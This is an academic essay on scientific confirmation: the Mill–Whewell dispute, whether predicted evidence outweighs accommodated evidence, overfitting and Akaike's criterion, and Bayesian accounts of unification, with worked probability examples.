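Whewell often compared nature to a text in cipher, a comparison Coko traces through several of Whewell's books. The observed facts are the symbols, and the mind supplies the key that makes them readable. Explaining known facts is like reading the visible part of the text, while predicting new ones is like working out the part that is still covered and then uncovering it to find that one was right.

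Whewell disputed Mill's claim that one more agreement between a hypothesis and the facts is nothing strange. He imagined someone copying a long row of letters of which the last half dozen are hidden. Anyone who guesses the hidden letters correctly must have understood the inscription, because copying the visible letters would give them no ground for guessing the rest.

Mill accepted that someone who can read the visible letters of an inscription as sensible words in a known language has probably found the right reading. But he thought that correctly guessing the last few letters without seeing them adds little support, because a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters would probably fit the few remaining ones too. This could happen, for example, if somebody wrote the inscription to have two meanings.

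Suppose, for example, that numbers stand for letters, and that one reader takes 1, 2 and 3 to mean H, I and L, while another takes them to mean B, A and L. The first reader expects the next word to be "hill" and the second expects "ball", so both predict 1 2 3 3. If those numbers are then uncovered, both readers have predicted correctly, but at least one of them has misread the text.

The hidden letters support a reading more strongly when a wrong reading would rarely get them right. Suppose the visible letters have already given a reading a probability of 0.8. If wrong readings that fit the visible letters would also fit the hidden ones nine times out of ten, uncovering them raises the probability only to about 0.82. If wrong readings would fit only one time in ten, it rises to about 0.98. Mill assumed something like the first case, and was entitled to, because he had stipulated that there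 were too many visible letters for chance to explain the fit. Whewell was answering a slightly different question. His copyist has no reading, only a record of the visible letters, so the hidden letters are what distinguish the copyist from someone who has a reading.

The same facts can have two interpretations without anyone contriving them. This happens whenever two theories share their equations but differ about what lies behind them, as theories of light with and without an ether can.

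On the same pages Whewell offered a harder case, in which two people decipher different inscriptions and arrive at the same alphabet. He did not write it as an answer to the double sense, but it works as one. An author might contrive a single text to make sense under a wrong alphabet, but it would be much stranger if the same alphabet also made sense of a second, unrelated text. Mill's reply about the double sense deals only with a single inscription.

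Mill could still have objected that the alphabet might be only nearly right. If the decipherers have confused two rare letters, both inscriptions will read well despite the mistake. Two inscriptions that read well make it very unlikely that the alphabet is entirely wrong, but they don't guarantee every letter in it.

### Whewell's reply of 1849

Whewell and Mill also disagreed about how scientists find a hypothesis. In *Of induction*, his 1849 reply to Mill's book, Whewell objected that Mill's experimental methods begin after the hard part is over. We can apply the Method of Difference once we have a case labelled A, B and C, followed by effects a, b and c, but we have to work out those labels ourselves. Kepler had to extract a shape from a long list of positions in the sky before he had anything to compare, and Whewell's theory of colligation described this work. Whewell also doubted that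 many great discoveries had been made by Mill's methods.

In later editions Mill conceded that the greatest difficulty is obtaining the evidence and putting it into a testable form. He replied that people had made the same complaint about the syllogism, the standard form of deductive argument, yet it is still useful to know what a valid argument looks like. He insisted that scientists had made discoveries by his methods, since any discovery by observation and experiment must use one of them. Even if they had not, he argued, the methods would still be the only way to prove a causal law.

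Mill's reply is fair on the question of proof. Coko adds that Mill never expected direct experiment to account for most of physics, and gave that role to the Deductive Method. But the reply does not refute Whewell's complaint as a description of how science works. McRae (1974), in *Mill’s System of Logic*, observes that almost every later logic textbook that discussed induction included Mill's methods, usually with some criticism.

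This dispute rested on a disagreement about what induction is. Mill held that all inference runs from particular cases to particular cases. In McRae's account, the evidence that the Duke of Wellington, then still alive, would die was that John, Thomas and other people had died. The general statement that all men are mortal adds nothing to that evidence. Mill was therefore willing to say that a dog that avoids fire after being burnt has made an induction. Whewell thought this made the word meaningless. A skilled billiard player can make one ball strike another at the right speed without thinking of the law of momentum, but on Whewell's view only someone who grasps the law as a general truth has made an induction.

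Mill and Whewell disagreed about Kepler for the same reason. Mill thought that Kepler had merely described the orbit of Mars. In his view, anyone able to watch the planet trace its path would have seen the ellipse, but nobody could, so Kepler tried shapes he already knew until one fitted. For Mill, the induction came only when Kepler concluded that Mars had also passed through the points between the observations and would keep to the same curve. Whewell replied that without those conclusions there is no orbit to describe. He seems right, since fitting a curve to the observed positions already involves a claim about the unobserved ones. Description and induction are therefore hard to separate here.

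Snyder (1997), in *The Mill-Whewell Debate*, argues that Mill and Whewell were both inductivists who disagreed about what inductive reasoning is and what conclusions it can reach. She thinks many interpreters have misread their quarrel as one about whether science should be inductive. Whewell allowed scientists to infer a property or cause shared by the observed members of a class and then extend it to the unobserved members, but Mill rejected this kind of inference. Whewell's induction, unlike Mill's, can therefore lead to things nobody can see, such as molecules and light waves. Snyder also suggests that Whewell's account is closer than Mill's to what Kepler, Newton and Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who developed the wave theory of light, did.

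Snyder's reading explains why Whewell and Mill kept talking past each other about the ether. Whewell thought scientists had reached the wave theory by reasoning from the facts, so a successful prediction added support to a conclusion they already had grounds to accept. Mill thought the ether was an invention with no such grounds. But even if Snyder is right about how scientists work, their conclusions could still be false. Fresnel could reason exactly as Whewell described and be wrong about the ether.

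### Where each argument holds

Mill was right that agreement with the facts cannot separate hypotheses that imply the same facts, even when those facts were predicted in advance. But he was wrong to conclude that the agreement is no evidence at all, because the facts can rule out other hypotheses and so make each of the remaining ones more probable.

Mill was also less demanding when he liked the inquiry. He wrote that we can conclude that a man was murdered, even without a witness, if no other known cause could have produced the signs on and around the body. Yet he objected to the ether because some unknown cause might produce the same effects. A defender of Mill can reasonably reply that we have long experience of murders and none of ethers, so the list of known causes is more likely to be complete in a murder case. But this defence makes excluding other causes a matter of degree, so a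 scientist could be fairly confident in a cause without having excluded every alternative.

Whewell had the better of an exchange that Mill thought he had won. Mill said that two conflicting hypotheses can account for all the known facts, and Whewell answered that he knew of no such case where the facts were numerous and complicated. Mill replied that Whewell had contradicted himself by writing that followers of Descartes modified the vortices until they gave the same results as Newton's theory. But Mill admitted that the modified vortices did not explain the precession of the equinoxes, and excused this on the ground that neither side was thinking about precession at the time. On Whewell's view, precession is exactly the kind of fact on which to compare the two theories, because nobody had adjusted the vortices to fit it. The vortices did worse than gravitation there, though they matched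 it on the facts to which people had adjusted them.

Mill supposed that there were probably a thousand other hypotheses, just as possible as the known ones, that our minds cannot conceive because nothing in our experience resembles them. If a thousand rivals fit the facts as well as the ether hypothesis, and all had started out equally probable, the probability of the ether hypothesis could be no more than about one in a thousand. But Mill could not count hypotheses that he could not conceive, or show that they would fit the facts.

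## Does evidence count for more when it was predicted than when it was fitted?

Mill thought that a hypothesis gains no more support from predicting a fact than from explaining one already known. Most people instinctively disagree. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines choosing between two financial advisers whose detailed theories of what moves the markets both fit the last five years of prices. One adviser proposed their theory before the five years began, and the other did so after they had ended. Barnes uses the example to show how natural it is to trust the adviser who made the predictions.

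The preference is also puzzling, because both theories fit the same prices. If it matters when and why someone thought of a theory, anyone judging the theory has to look into the life of the person who invented it. Barnes calls this consequence "biographicalism" and says it is the main reason many philosophers reject predictivism.

### New to everyone, or new to the theory

Karl Popper, the best-known defender of prediction among twentieth-century philosophers, thought a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we did not have the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he admired general relativity for making such predictions. He complained that the theories of Marx and Freud made none, because their supporters could adjust them to explain anything that happened. But Popper thought no evidence, not even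 a successful prediction, could make a theory more probable. In his view, scientists could only accept a theory tentatively until something refuted it.

A risky prediction in Popper's sense has to concern something that nobody yet knows. This requirement of novelty in time makes the strength of evidence depend on dates that seem irrelevant. If a historian found that a forgotten astronomer had recorded an effect a year before a physicist predicted it, the evidence for the physicist's theory would not become weaker. Most philosophers have therefore turned to use-novelty, which counts a fact as novel if the theorist did not use it in forming the theory.

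Whether a theorist used a fact to build a theory is harder to check than when the fact was discovered. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that others often cannot see how scientists construct their theories, and that it is not clear what counts as using a fact. A theorist who knows a result may also tailor a theory to it without noticing. Schindler sees this as an argument for novelty in time after all, because nobody can fit a theory to a fact that nobody has discovered. That seems right, but it means the date matters only because it guarantees that the theory was not fitted to the fact, which we would otherwise have to investigate.

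Suspicion of fitted evidence matters because people can lie about whether they predicted it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers some evidence, alters her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that she will find it. Most of us think she has done something like fabricating a result. But she reported the evidence correctly and her theory fits it, so she lied only about the order of events. If the order doesn't affect how much the evidence counts, it is hard to say what she gained by lying.

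Strong and weak predictivism give different explanations of why predicted evidence might count for more than fitted evidence. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is in itself better than accommodation (fitting a theory to known evidence). Weak predictivism holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory without needless complications. Similarly, a long queue outside a restaurant is a sign of good food but doesn't improve it, and someone who has already eaten there can ignore the queue.

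### Fitted evidence can be strong evidence

Some philosophers have held that a hypothesis gets no support from evidence that its author used to build it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis, so their agreement with it is no evidence for it. Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. A stated hypothesis has fixed content, so a given result either agrees with it or doesn't, but the experiment could have come out differently.

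Howson's counterexample uses an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose we draw a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and get black 620 times. We then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. We chose those figures only because of the draws, yet the draws are excellent evidence for them, because a sample of this size would rarely be off by more than three percentage points.

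*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) adds that Giere's view has an absurd consequence. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted many results, and a scientist modifies it to fit one more while keeping its agreement with the others. The scientist has designed the new version to fit all those results, so on Giere's view it has no support, while the old version, which fits fewer facts, remains well supported.

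Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks instead how severe a test the hypothesis has passed. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false. Her example is a teacher who calculates the average test score of a class and announces it. The teacher built this claim entirely from the scores, and the method would have produced a claim that fitted them whatever they were. But it would not have produced this claim if the average had been different, so the claim has passed about as severe a test as possible.

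Other hypotheses built from data have passed no such test. Mayo discusses a study that compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. Suppose researchers check 200 such pairs and count a correlation as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. They should expect about ten significant correlations even if no experience affects any trait. If they report only those ten, they will seem to have made ten discoveries.

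In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) objected that Mayo had changed her definition of severity between these examples. For the class average, she asks whether this particular claim would have passed if it were false, but for the correlations, she asks whether the search would have turned up some claim that passed. Mayo answered that both questions express one idea of severity. Whether or not she is right, only the search should be forbidden, and a ban on building hypotheses from data would also forbid calculating the average.

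### The person who called 99 coins

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) contains the most discussed argument for predictivism. One person watches 99 tosses of a fair coin, which come up in no apparent order, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before the first toss. Her first 99 are right, and her last is also heads. Both people have endorsed the same list of 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support it, but almost everyone would be more willing to bet on heads when the second person predicts it.

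Bayes's rule explains why. Suppose the chance that a person has a reliable way of foreseeing coin tosses is only one in a million. The chance of calling 99 tosses correctly by luck is ½ multiplied by itself 99 times, or 2⁻⁹⁹, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. To compare the explanations, multiply each prior by the probability of the success it has to explain:

reliable method : luck ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 1 : 1 × 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, or about 6 × 10²³ to 1

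It was very improbable beforehand that the caller had a reliable method, but guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is far more improbable. So the caller will almost certainly be right about the hundredth toss too.

The person who recited the results would have got all 99 right whether or not he could predict tosses. His success therefore leaves the chance that he has a reliable method at one in a million, and the chance that he is right about the next toss at 0.5000005.

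This is weak predictivism, because the calls matter only as evidence that the method is reliable. If we learned that the caller had copied her list from a random-number generator, we would attribute her success to luck and stop trusting her. Maher's calculation assumes that a method is either perfect or no better than chance, but he later showed that the result also holds when reliability comes in degrees.

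Marc Lange changed the example to show that prediction itself may not be what adds support. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads. Someone who has only watched them can now forecast the next toss about as credibly as someone who predicted them all. Lange's explanation is that a disordered list looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected claims in which the truth of some is no reason to believe the others. When someone correctly predicts such a list, we conclude that something we haven't noticed connects its parts. When the pattern is obvious, we can see the connection without the prediction. Lange thinks theories fitted to known facts are more often arbitrary conjunctions, and that this is why they deserve less trust.

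The strength of Maher's example also depends on how many people tried to call the tosses. Douglas and Magnus report Barnes's observation that in a large enough community of coin-callers, a successful one looks like a lottery winner. The chance of calling 20 tosses correctly by luck is about one in a million. If a million people try, we should expect about one to succeed, and it would be a mistake to single that person out afterwards as remarkable. For 99 tosses, we would need about 6 × 10²⁹ people to expect one lucky success, so luck is not a plausible explanation for Maher's caller, but it could explain a stock-picker's ten good years.

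Applying the example to science raises a more serious difficulty. The caller either has a reliable method or is guessing, but a scientific theory can be wrong and still predict well for reasons other than luck. Epicycles gave correct eclipses because they reproduced the apparent motions of the sun and moon. So a run of successful predictions can make it nearly certain that a theory is reliable for predictions of that kind, while leaving open whether its account of the heavens is true.

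Roger White made a related argument in 2003 about why a theorist selects a theory that implies a given fact. She may have designed the theory to imply it, or the process that led her to the theory may have been reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's arrow is aimed at the target. The fit between theory and fact is evidence of reliable aim if she didn't design the theory to fit, but not if she did. White rejects the common claim that when nobody built a theory to fit a fact, only the theory's truth can explain why it fits, because whether a theory implies a fact is a matter of logic and needs no explanation.

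### Free parameters and the wavelength of sodium light

John Worrall, another philosopher of science, attributes the difference to the theory rather than the theorist. In his account, a theory has a core claim and often free parameters, quantities that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory is that light is a periodic disturbance in a medium. This implies that every pure colour has a wavelength, but doesn't specify its value.

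The yellow light of a sodium lamp shows what follows. When it passes through two narrow slits, bright and dark bands appear on a screen behind them, and the wave theory connects the spacing of the bands with the wavelength:

wavelength = spacing of the bands × distance between the slits ÷ distance to the screen

Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1,000 mm away, and the bright bands are 1.18 mm apart. The wavelength is then 1.18 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00059 mm. The wave theory with this wavelength fits the spacing exactly, but if the spacing had been different, a different wavelength would have fitted it just as well. Worrall therefore says that the measurement gives only conditional support. If we already have reason to accept the wave theory, the measurement is a good reason to accept this version of it, but it is no reason to accept the wave theory itself.

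If we replace the two slits with a single slit 0.1 mm wide, the theory implies that the first dark band on each side will lie 5.9 mm from the center of the pattern (wavelength × distance to the screen ÷ width of the slit, or 0.00059 × 1,000 ÷ 0.1). Nothing remains to adjust, so a band there supports the wavelength and the wave theory together. Worrall calls this unconditional support. It makes no difference whether someone had measured the band a century earlier.

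On Worrall's account, one experiment can provide both kinds of evidence. The scientist used the spacing of the bands to find the wavelength, but did not need that measurement to predict that evenly spaced bands would appear. Two beams of particles would not obviously produce them. The existence of the bands therefore supports the core of the wave theory, although their exact spacing does not.

Schindler finds two incompatible accounts in Worrall's writings. In the first, how much the evidence counts depends on whether the theorist used it. In the second, it depends on whether the theory has a free parameter that the evidence could fix, regardless of what the theorist did. Worrall's considered view is closer to the second, since he came to ask whether a theorist needed the evidence, not whether anyone used it. This view is also easier to defend, because using a fact without needing it doesn't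 weaken the theory's support, and others can check what a theory leaves open without knowing how the theorist worked.

### Overfitting and the price of a parameter

Hitchcock and Sober explain why free parameters are dangerous even when the theory behind them is sound. A curve with enough free parameters can pass through every point on a graph, but it will then follow the measurement errors, or noise, as well as the real pattern, a problem called overfitting. An overfitted curve will often predict new measurements badly, because their errors will be different.

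The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way in 1973 to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data of the same kind. Take the curve in the family that fits best, find the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the data, and subtract the number of adjustable parameters:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of parameters

Suppose a straight line has a log-likelihood of −20. It has three parameters (its slope, its height and the typical size of the errors), so its score is −20 − 3 = −23. A wavier curve with nine parameters fits more closely, with a log-likelihood of −17, but its score is −17 − 9 = −26. The line's score is higher and therefore better. These are natural logarithms, so the wavier curve's gain of 3 in log-likelihood means that it makes the data about 20 times as probable. With six extra parameters, it would have to make the data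 more than 400 times as probable to score higher than the line.

Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers from all of it. If we can calculate both theories' scores, we should compare them and ignore how the scientists worked. If the two theories are the same, there is no choice to make. But if we know only that Penny predicted data that Annie fitted, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method used fails to guard against overfitting. For example, a woman who measures her desk at 150 cm and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 cm wide has fitted her hypothesis to the data without doing anything wrong.

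Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula can replace prediction so easily. Akaike's result depends on assumptions that calculating the score does not test, and someone has to decide what counts as an adjustable parameter. Someone could fix eight of the wavy curve's nine numbers at their best-fitting values and declare them part of the theory. The curve would then have one adjustable parameter and score −18, well ahead of the line. This would be cheating unless there was a reason for those values that was independent of the data. The finished curve looks the same either way, so to score it properly we need to know how the values were chosen, or else test the curve on new data.

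*Model Selection*, a chapter on Akaike's method, argues that no universal rule tells us to prefer simpler hypotheses, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the particular subject. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses cases, described by the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, in which statistical models match their noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. Counting parameters is therefore an imperfect warning of overfitting. We know the close fit was harmless in these cases because the models succeeded on new data.

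### Keynes, Howson and the support a hypothesis starts with

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it. If the data then agree, the hypothesis is supported by both the data and that earlier reason, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data is supported only by the data. If the earlier hypothesis was merely a guess, Keynes thought, proposing it first adds no support.

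Howson compares two ways of drawing a bizarrely irregular curve. In one, someone plots a set of points and draws the curve through them. In the other, someone draws the curve on blank paper, and the points later fall on it. A follower of Keynes can explain why the second case is astonishing. Nobody would draw such a curve on blank paper without a reason, so we suspect that the person knew something.

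Howson also showed how a free parameter can reduce the support a theory receives, without any rule against fitting. Suppose two rival theories each have a probability of 0.2. One predicts a particular result outright, while the other leaves open a quantity with ten equally probable values, only one of which yields the result. The version with that value therefore starts with a probability of 0.02. Both it and the rival theory make the result certain, so observing the result leaves the odds between them at 1 to 10. The two theories began equally probable, but the one that made a definite prediction is now ten times as probable as the one that had to be adjusted. The calculation does not depend on when the result was found or whether anyone used it to construct the theory.

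This is much the same effect that Worrall described, and it gives a reason to doubt that Vulcan existed that does not depend on the astronomers' motives. An unseen planet might have had any of many masses and orbits, and only some combinations would have produced Mercury's drift. The evidence could raise the probability of those combinations, but each began with only a small share of the probability that any such planet existed.

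Keynes and Howson argue persuasively against strong predictivism, but their argument is compatible with weak predictivism and almost implies it. If predictions usually come from people with independent reasons, a successful prediction is a sign that such reasons exist, which is worth knowing when we can't see the reasons themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both men's arguments predate the distinction between the strong and weak views, so it is unclear what they would have said about the weak one.

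A Bayesian who argues in this way must also answer the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised as an objection in 1980. Howson's repair uses the probabilities of someone who has not yet heard of the evidence, in this case Mercury's drift. Suppose this person gives general relativity a probability of 0.1 and thinks Mercury would have a 0.05 chance of drifting by the observed amount if the theory were false. Learning of the drift would raise the theory's probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 0.69.

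It isn't always clear what that person would believe. Nobody would have thought of Vulcan without the drift, so we have to imagine someone assigning a probability to a planet they had no reason to suspect. Still, the repair handles known facts sensibly, and it doesn't penalize a hypothesis for having been fitted to them. Any penalty has to come from an adjusted hypothesis's low initial probability.

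### When fitted evidence might be better

Bad research practices can corrupt even data that scientists collect after proposing a theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) reports that Syrjänen made this argument in 2023 against the idea that prediction protects us from practices such as overfitting and searching through data for a hypothesis. Syrjänen concluded that, in current circumstances, prediction and accommodation are "roughly on a par", or accommodation may even be superior.

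Dellsén uses the risk of fraud to argue for accommodation. A scientist who has predicted a result may invent measurements or leave out awkward ones to obtain it. One who is still looking for a hypothesis has no such motive, because she can change the hypothesis to suit the data. Scientists can also distort results without meaning to. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected through slight changes in the brightness of a spark. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect too, although N-rays do not exist.

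To calculate the difference, Dellsén uses a version of Bayes's rule for evidence that is itself uncertain, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 if the reported data are accurate and 0.1 if they aren't. If a scientist fitted the hypothesis to the data, and we are 98% confident that the data are accurate, its probability is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.59. If the scientist predicted the data, and we are only 90% confident that they are accurate, its probability is 0.55. Dellsén thinks that in most cases prediction and fitting each have an advantage, and that there is no obvious way to tell which is larger.

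Outright fraud may be uncommon, though Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. The advantage of prediction over fitting also disappears when we collected the data ourselves and know they are sound.

Dellsén defines accommodation by whether the scientist designed the hypothesis to fit the data, but his argument for its advantage depends on whether the data or the hypothesis came first. Nobody could have faked the observations of Mercury to support general relativity, because astronomers made them before the theory existed. Yet by Dellsén's own definition, the drift in Mercury's orbit was a prediction of the theory. Data are protected against this kind of fraud when they are older than the hypothesis or come from someone with no stake in it. Known facts that a theorist did not use have this protection, and they also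 avoid the suspicion that the hypothesis was fitted to them.

### The order of evidence in a murder case

Mortera and Thompson give an example in which order makes a large difference, and explain why. They base it closely on a California trial in which Thompson advised the defence. Police arrest a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer to death. The dealer's blood is on his clothes. He says he was buying drugs when a third man, "a huge Samoan guy", attacked the dealer. A consultant finds that one bloodstain at the scene came from neither the dealer nor the defendant, and that its DNA profile is very rare in most populations but much more common among Samoans.

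The DNA report seems to confirm the defendant's unlikely story if he described the killer before learning of the report. If he already knew of it, he may have invented the story to match.

Mortera and Thompson build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, that treats what the defendant knew as a separate item. They begin with guilt and innocence equally probable. They estimate, for example, a 0.9 probability that witnesses would report seeing nobody else in the area if he is guilty, and 0.1 if he is innocent. When they add their estimates for his running away, the blood and his silence under questioning, the evidence other than the DNA and his story makes guilt about 38 times as probable as innocence.

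They also estimate that a guilty man who did not know of the report would have a 5% chance of blaming a Samoan, while one who did know would certainly do so. If a third man was the killer, there is a 1% chance that he was Samoan, in which case a truthful witness would say so. If the killer was not Samoan, an innocent defendant who knew of the report would still have a 50% chance of saying that he was. For simplicity, suppose that a stain of this kind would turn up 90% of the time if the killer was Samoan and 0.1% of the time otherwise. The table gives the probability of both the DNA result and the story.

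| | If the defendant is guilty | If a third man was the killer |
|---|---|---|
| **He did not know of the report** | 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| **He knew of the report** | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0095 |

If he did not know about the report, the story and the stain together favour innocence by 180 to 1, and the probability of guilt falls from about 97% to 17%. If he did know, they favour innocence by only 9.5 to 1, and the probability of guilt is still about 80%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the left-hand column, because a guilty man is 20 times as likely to tell this story if he knows about the report.

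The date of the laboratory test does not affect this calculation. The laboratory could have finished its report a month before the defendant spoke, and his story would be just as impressive as long as he did not know about the report. Mortera and Thompson conclude that the value of new evidence depends on the particular connections between theory and evidence, and that prediction is only sometimes relevant to those connections.

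### What a prediction can reveal

The arguments about curves and coins reach different conclusions because they differ in how much we know. Hitchcock and Sober say that if two scientists propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted the data. In their curve-fitting case, we can see everything that bears on the theory, including the data and the number of parameters. Maher's two people also endorse the same list of tosses, but it matters a great deal who predicted them, because that person may know something we don't, and her success is our only evidence of it.

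Barnes's own theory of predictivism applies this idea to scientists. He considers a scientist's reasons for endorsing a theory rather than how she constructed it. A scientist who publicly endorses a theory before seeing certain evidence must have other reasons for endorsing it, including background beliefs she may never have stated in full. If the evidence then fits the theory, it supports those beliefs too.

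This leaves little room for strong predictivism. White defends a version of it, arguing that even a fully informed scientist cannot be completely certain how reliable a field's instruments and principles are, so she would still learn something from a successful prediction. But she would learn that the methods are reliable, so the prediction is again a sign of something else. White's argument shows that scientists will always have some use for such signs, but not that prediction has any value apart from what it indicates.

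The weaker claim holds up well if it isn't applied to every case. Exceptions include a fitted average, which is excellent evidence, and a lucky forecast from one of many forecasters, which is poor evidence. Douglas and Magnus think that prediction can be a sign of several things, including freedom from overfitting and the reliability of a scientist's methods, and that scientists never know enough to do without it. On this view, you have good reason to hire the adviser who predicted the market, because you can't judge the theories yourself. An economist who could examine both theories, count their adjustable parts and check the reasons behind them would have less need to know which adviser made the prediction.

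## Does explaining several kinds of fact count for more than explaining one?

In the earlier example, one fact raised the probability of a hypothesis from 0.10 to 0.36. The fact was certain if the hypothesis was true and had a probability of 0.2 if it was false. Suppose the hypothesis also explains a second fact with the same two probabilities. Of the original 1,000 hypotheses, all 100 true ones fit both facts. The first fact left 180 false ones. If these are no more likely than other false hypotheses to fit the second fact, a fifth of them, or 36, will fit it too. So 100 of the 136 hypotheses that fit both facts are true, and the probability rises to about 0.74.

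Now suppose the second fact was bound to accompany the first. For example, a thermometer that shows 20 degrees Celsius will also show 68 degrees on its Fahrenheit scale. All 180 false hypotheses that fit the first fact then fit the second, and the probability stays at 0.36. Many real cases lie in between. If the 180 false hypotheses each have a 60% chance of fitting the second fact, about 108 of them fit both facts and the probability rises to about 0.48.

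The difference between these cases comes from whether the two facts are independent, meaning that if the hypothesis is false, one fact doesn't make the other more probable. It can't come from the number of facts, because the hypothesis explains two in every case.

Facts of different kinds usually count for more because a wrong hypothesis that fits one kind is less likely to fit another. An epicycle scheme that gave the right date for 99 eclipses would probably get the next one right too, whether or not the heavens contain epicycles, so the hundredth eclipse would add very little support. But if a wrong theory of planetary orbits fits the orbits, that gives no reason to expect it to fit the tides. A difference in kind is only a rough guide to whether facts are independent, however. Fever speeds up the pulse, so a doctor who knows that a patient has a fever learns little from a fast pulse,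 even though temperature and pulse seem to be different kinds of symptom.

### How one fact can carry information about another

A hypothesis can also gain support by connecting facts that would otherwise be unrelated. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), Myrvold explains how, using the motion of Mars as an example. Seen from the earth, Mars takes 1.88 years to travel around the sky. About every 2.14 years it stops, temporarily moves backwards against the stars, and then resumes its usual direction.

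In Ptolemy's system, where the planets go around the earth, nothing requires the 1.88 years Mars takes to circle the zodiac to be related to the 2.14 years between its backward motions. Mars moves on an epicycle, and an astronomer could make it move backwards more or less often by changing the epicycle's speed. In Copernicus's system, Mars only seems to move backwards, because the earth is overtaking it. In a year the earth completes one lap of the sun and Mars completes 1 ÷ 1.88, or 0.532 of a lap. The earth therefore gains 0.468 of a lap each year, and needs 1 ÷ 0.468, or 2.14 years, to gain a whole one. Anyone who accepts this system can calculate either period from the other.

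Myrvold shows that the support two facts give a hypothesis splits into three parts. For facts A and B and a hypothesis H:

support from A and B together = support from A + support from B + unification

The terms have these definitions:

- support from A = log₂ [P(A | H) ÷ P(A | not H)], and likewise for B
- link between A and B if H is true = log₂ [P(A and B | H) ÷ (P(A | H) × P(B | H))]
- unification = link between A and B if H is true − link between A and B if H is false

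Here log₂ of a number is how many times you have to double 1 to reach it, so each unit of support doubles the odds in favour of H. The link, which Myrvold calls informational relevance, is zero if A and B are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable.

For Mars, suppose that before anyone measured the two numbers, each could have had any of 100 equally probable values, whichever system was right. Then neither the 1.88 years nor the 2.14 years favours either system on its own, and all of the support comes from the match between them. The chance of getting both numbers is 1 in 100 if Copernicus was right, since one fixes the other, and 1 in 10,000 if the numbers are unrelated. If those are the only two possibilities, the unification term is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, and the odds in favour of Copernicus become 100 times as great.

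The formula also covers the two updates at the start of this section. Each fact was five times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, which is 2.3 units of support. When the facts were independent, the unification term was zero and the odds rose 25-fold, from 1:9 to 25:9, a probability of 0.74. When the second fact was bound to accompany the first, whether or not the hypothesis was true, the unification term was −2.3, which cancelled the support from the second fact. So a hypothesis can gain a lot of support by explaining two kinds of fact even if it doesn't unify them in Myrvold's sense, as long as nothing else links them.

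Newton's work supplies a second example. Suppose that a single force from the sun acts on all the planets and weakens with some power of the distance. If that power were 2.1 instead of 2, the far point of a nearly circular orbit would move forward by about 19 degrees with each orbit. Kepler's third law would also change, with the square of the orbital period proportional to the distance to the power of 3.1 instead of the cube. So we can infer how the planets' periods depend on their distances from the fact that the far points barely move, and vice versa. If each planet had its own force, we couldn't infer much about either fact from the other.

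Myrvold's result follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it does not depend on the belief that nature is simple, which people have often used to defend unified theories. Copernicus's pupil Rheticus, for example, argued that God, like any good clockmaker, would not put in a superfluous wheel. The result also counters the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that the early choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy could only be a matter of taste, since both systems used more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate. Counting circles leaves out the match between the two numbers for Mars and the similar matches for the other planets.

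But those matches cannot show whether the earth moves. Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets go around the sun while the sun goes around the earth. His system has the same relative motions as Copernicus's, so it links the two numbers just as tightly, and the matches support it just as much.

### Unification is not the same as avoiding overfitting

A defender of Ptolemy could add a rule that keeps each planet's epicycle in step with the sun, as Ptolemy's finished system did. The two numbers for Mars then match in his system too, and this strengthened hypothesis gets the same 100-fold boost as Copernicus's. But only 1 in 100 of the possible epicycle speeds gives the match, so someone who knew nothing about the planets' motions should have given the strengthened hypothesis about a hundredth of the probability of Ptolemy's system as a whole. The boost only makes up for this lower starting probability.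 Howson reasoned the same way about a theory with a free parameter.

Someone with strong evidence of another kind could still reasonably prefer Ptolemy's system. Ptolemy thought that a turning earth would leave behind the clouds and anything thrown into the air. On that view of physics, Copernicus's hypothesis would have been so improbable to begin with that even a large boost to its probability might not have been enough.

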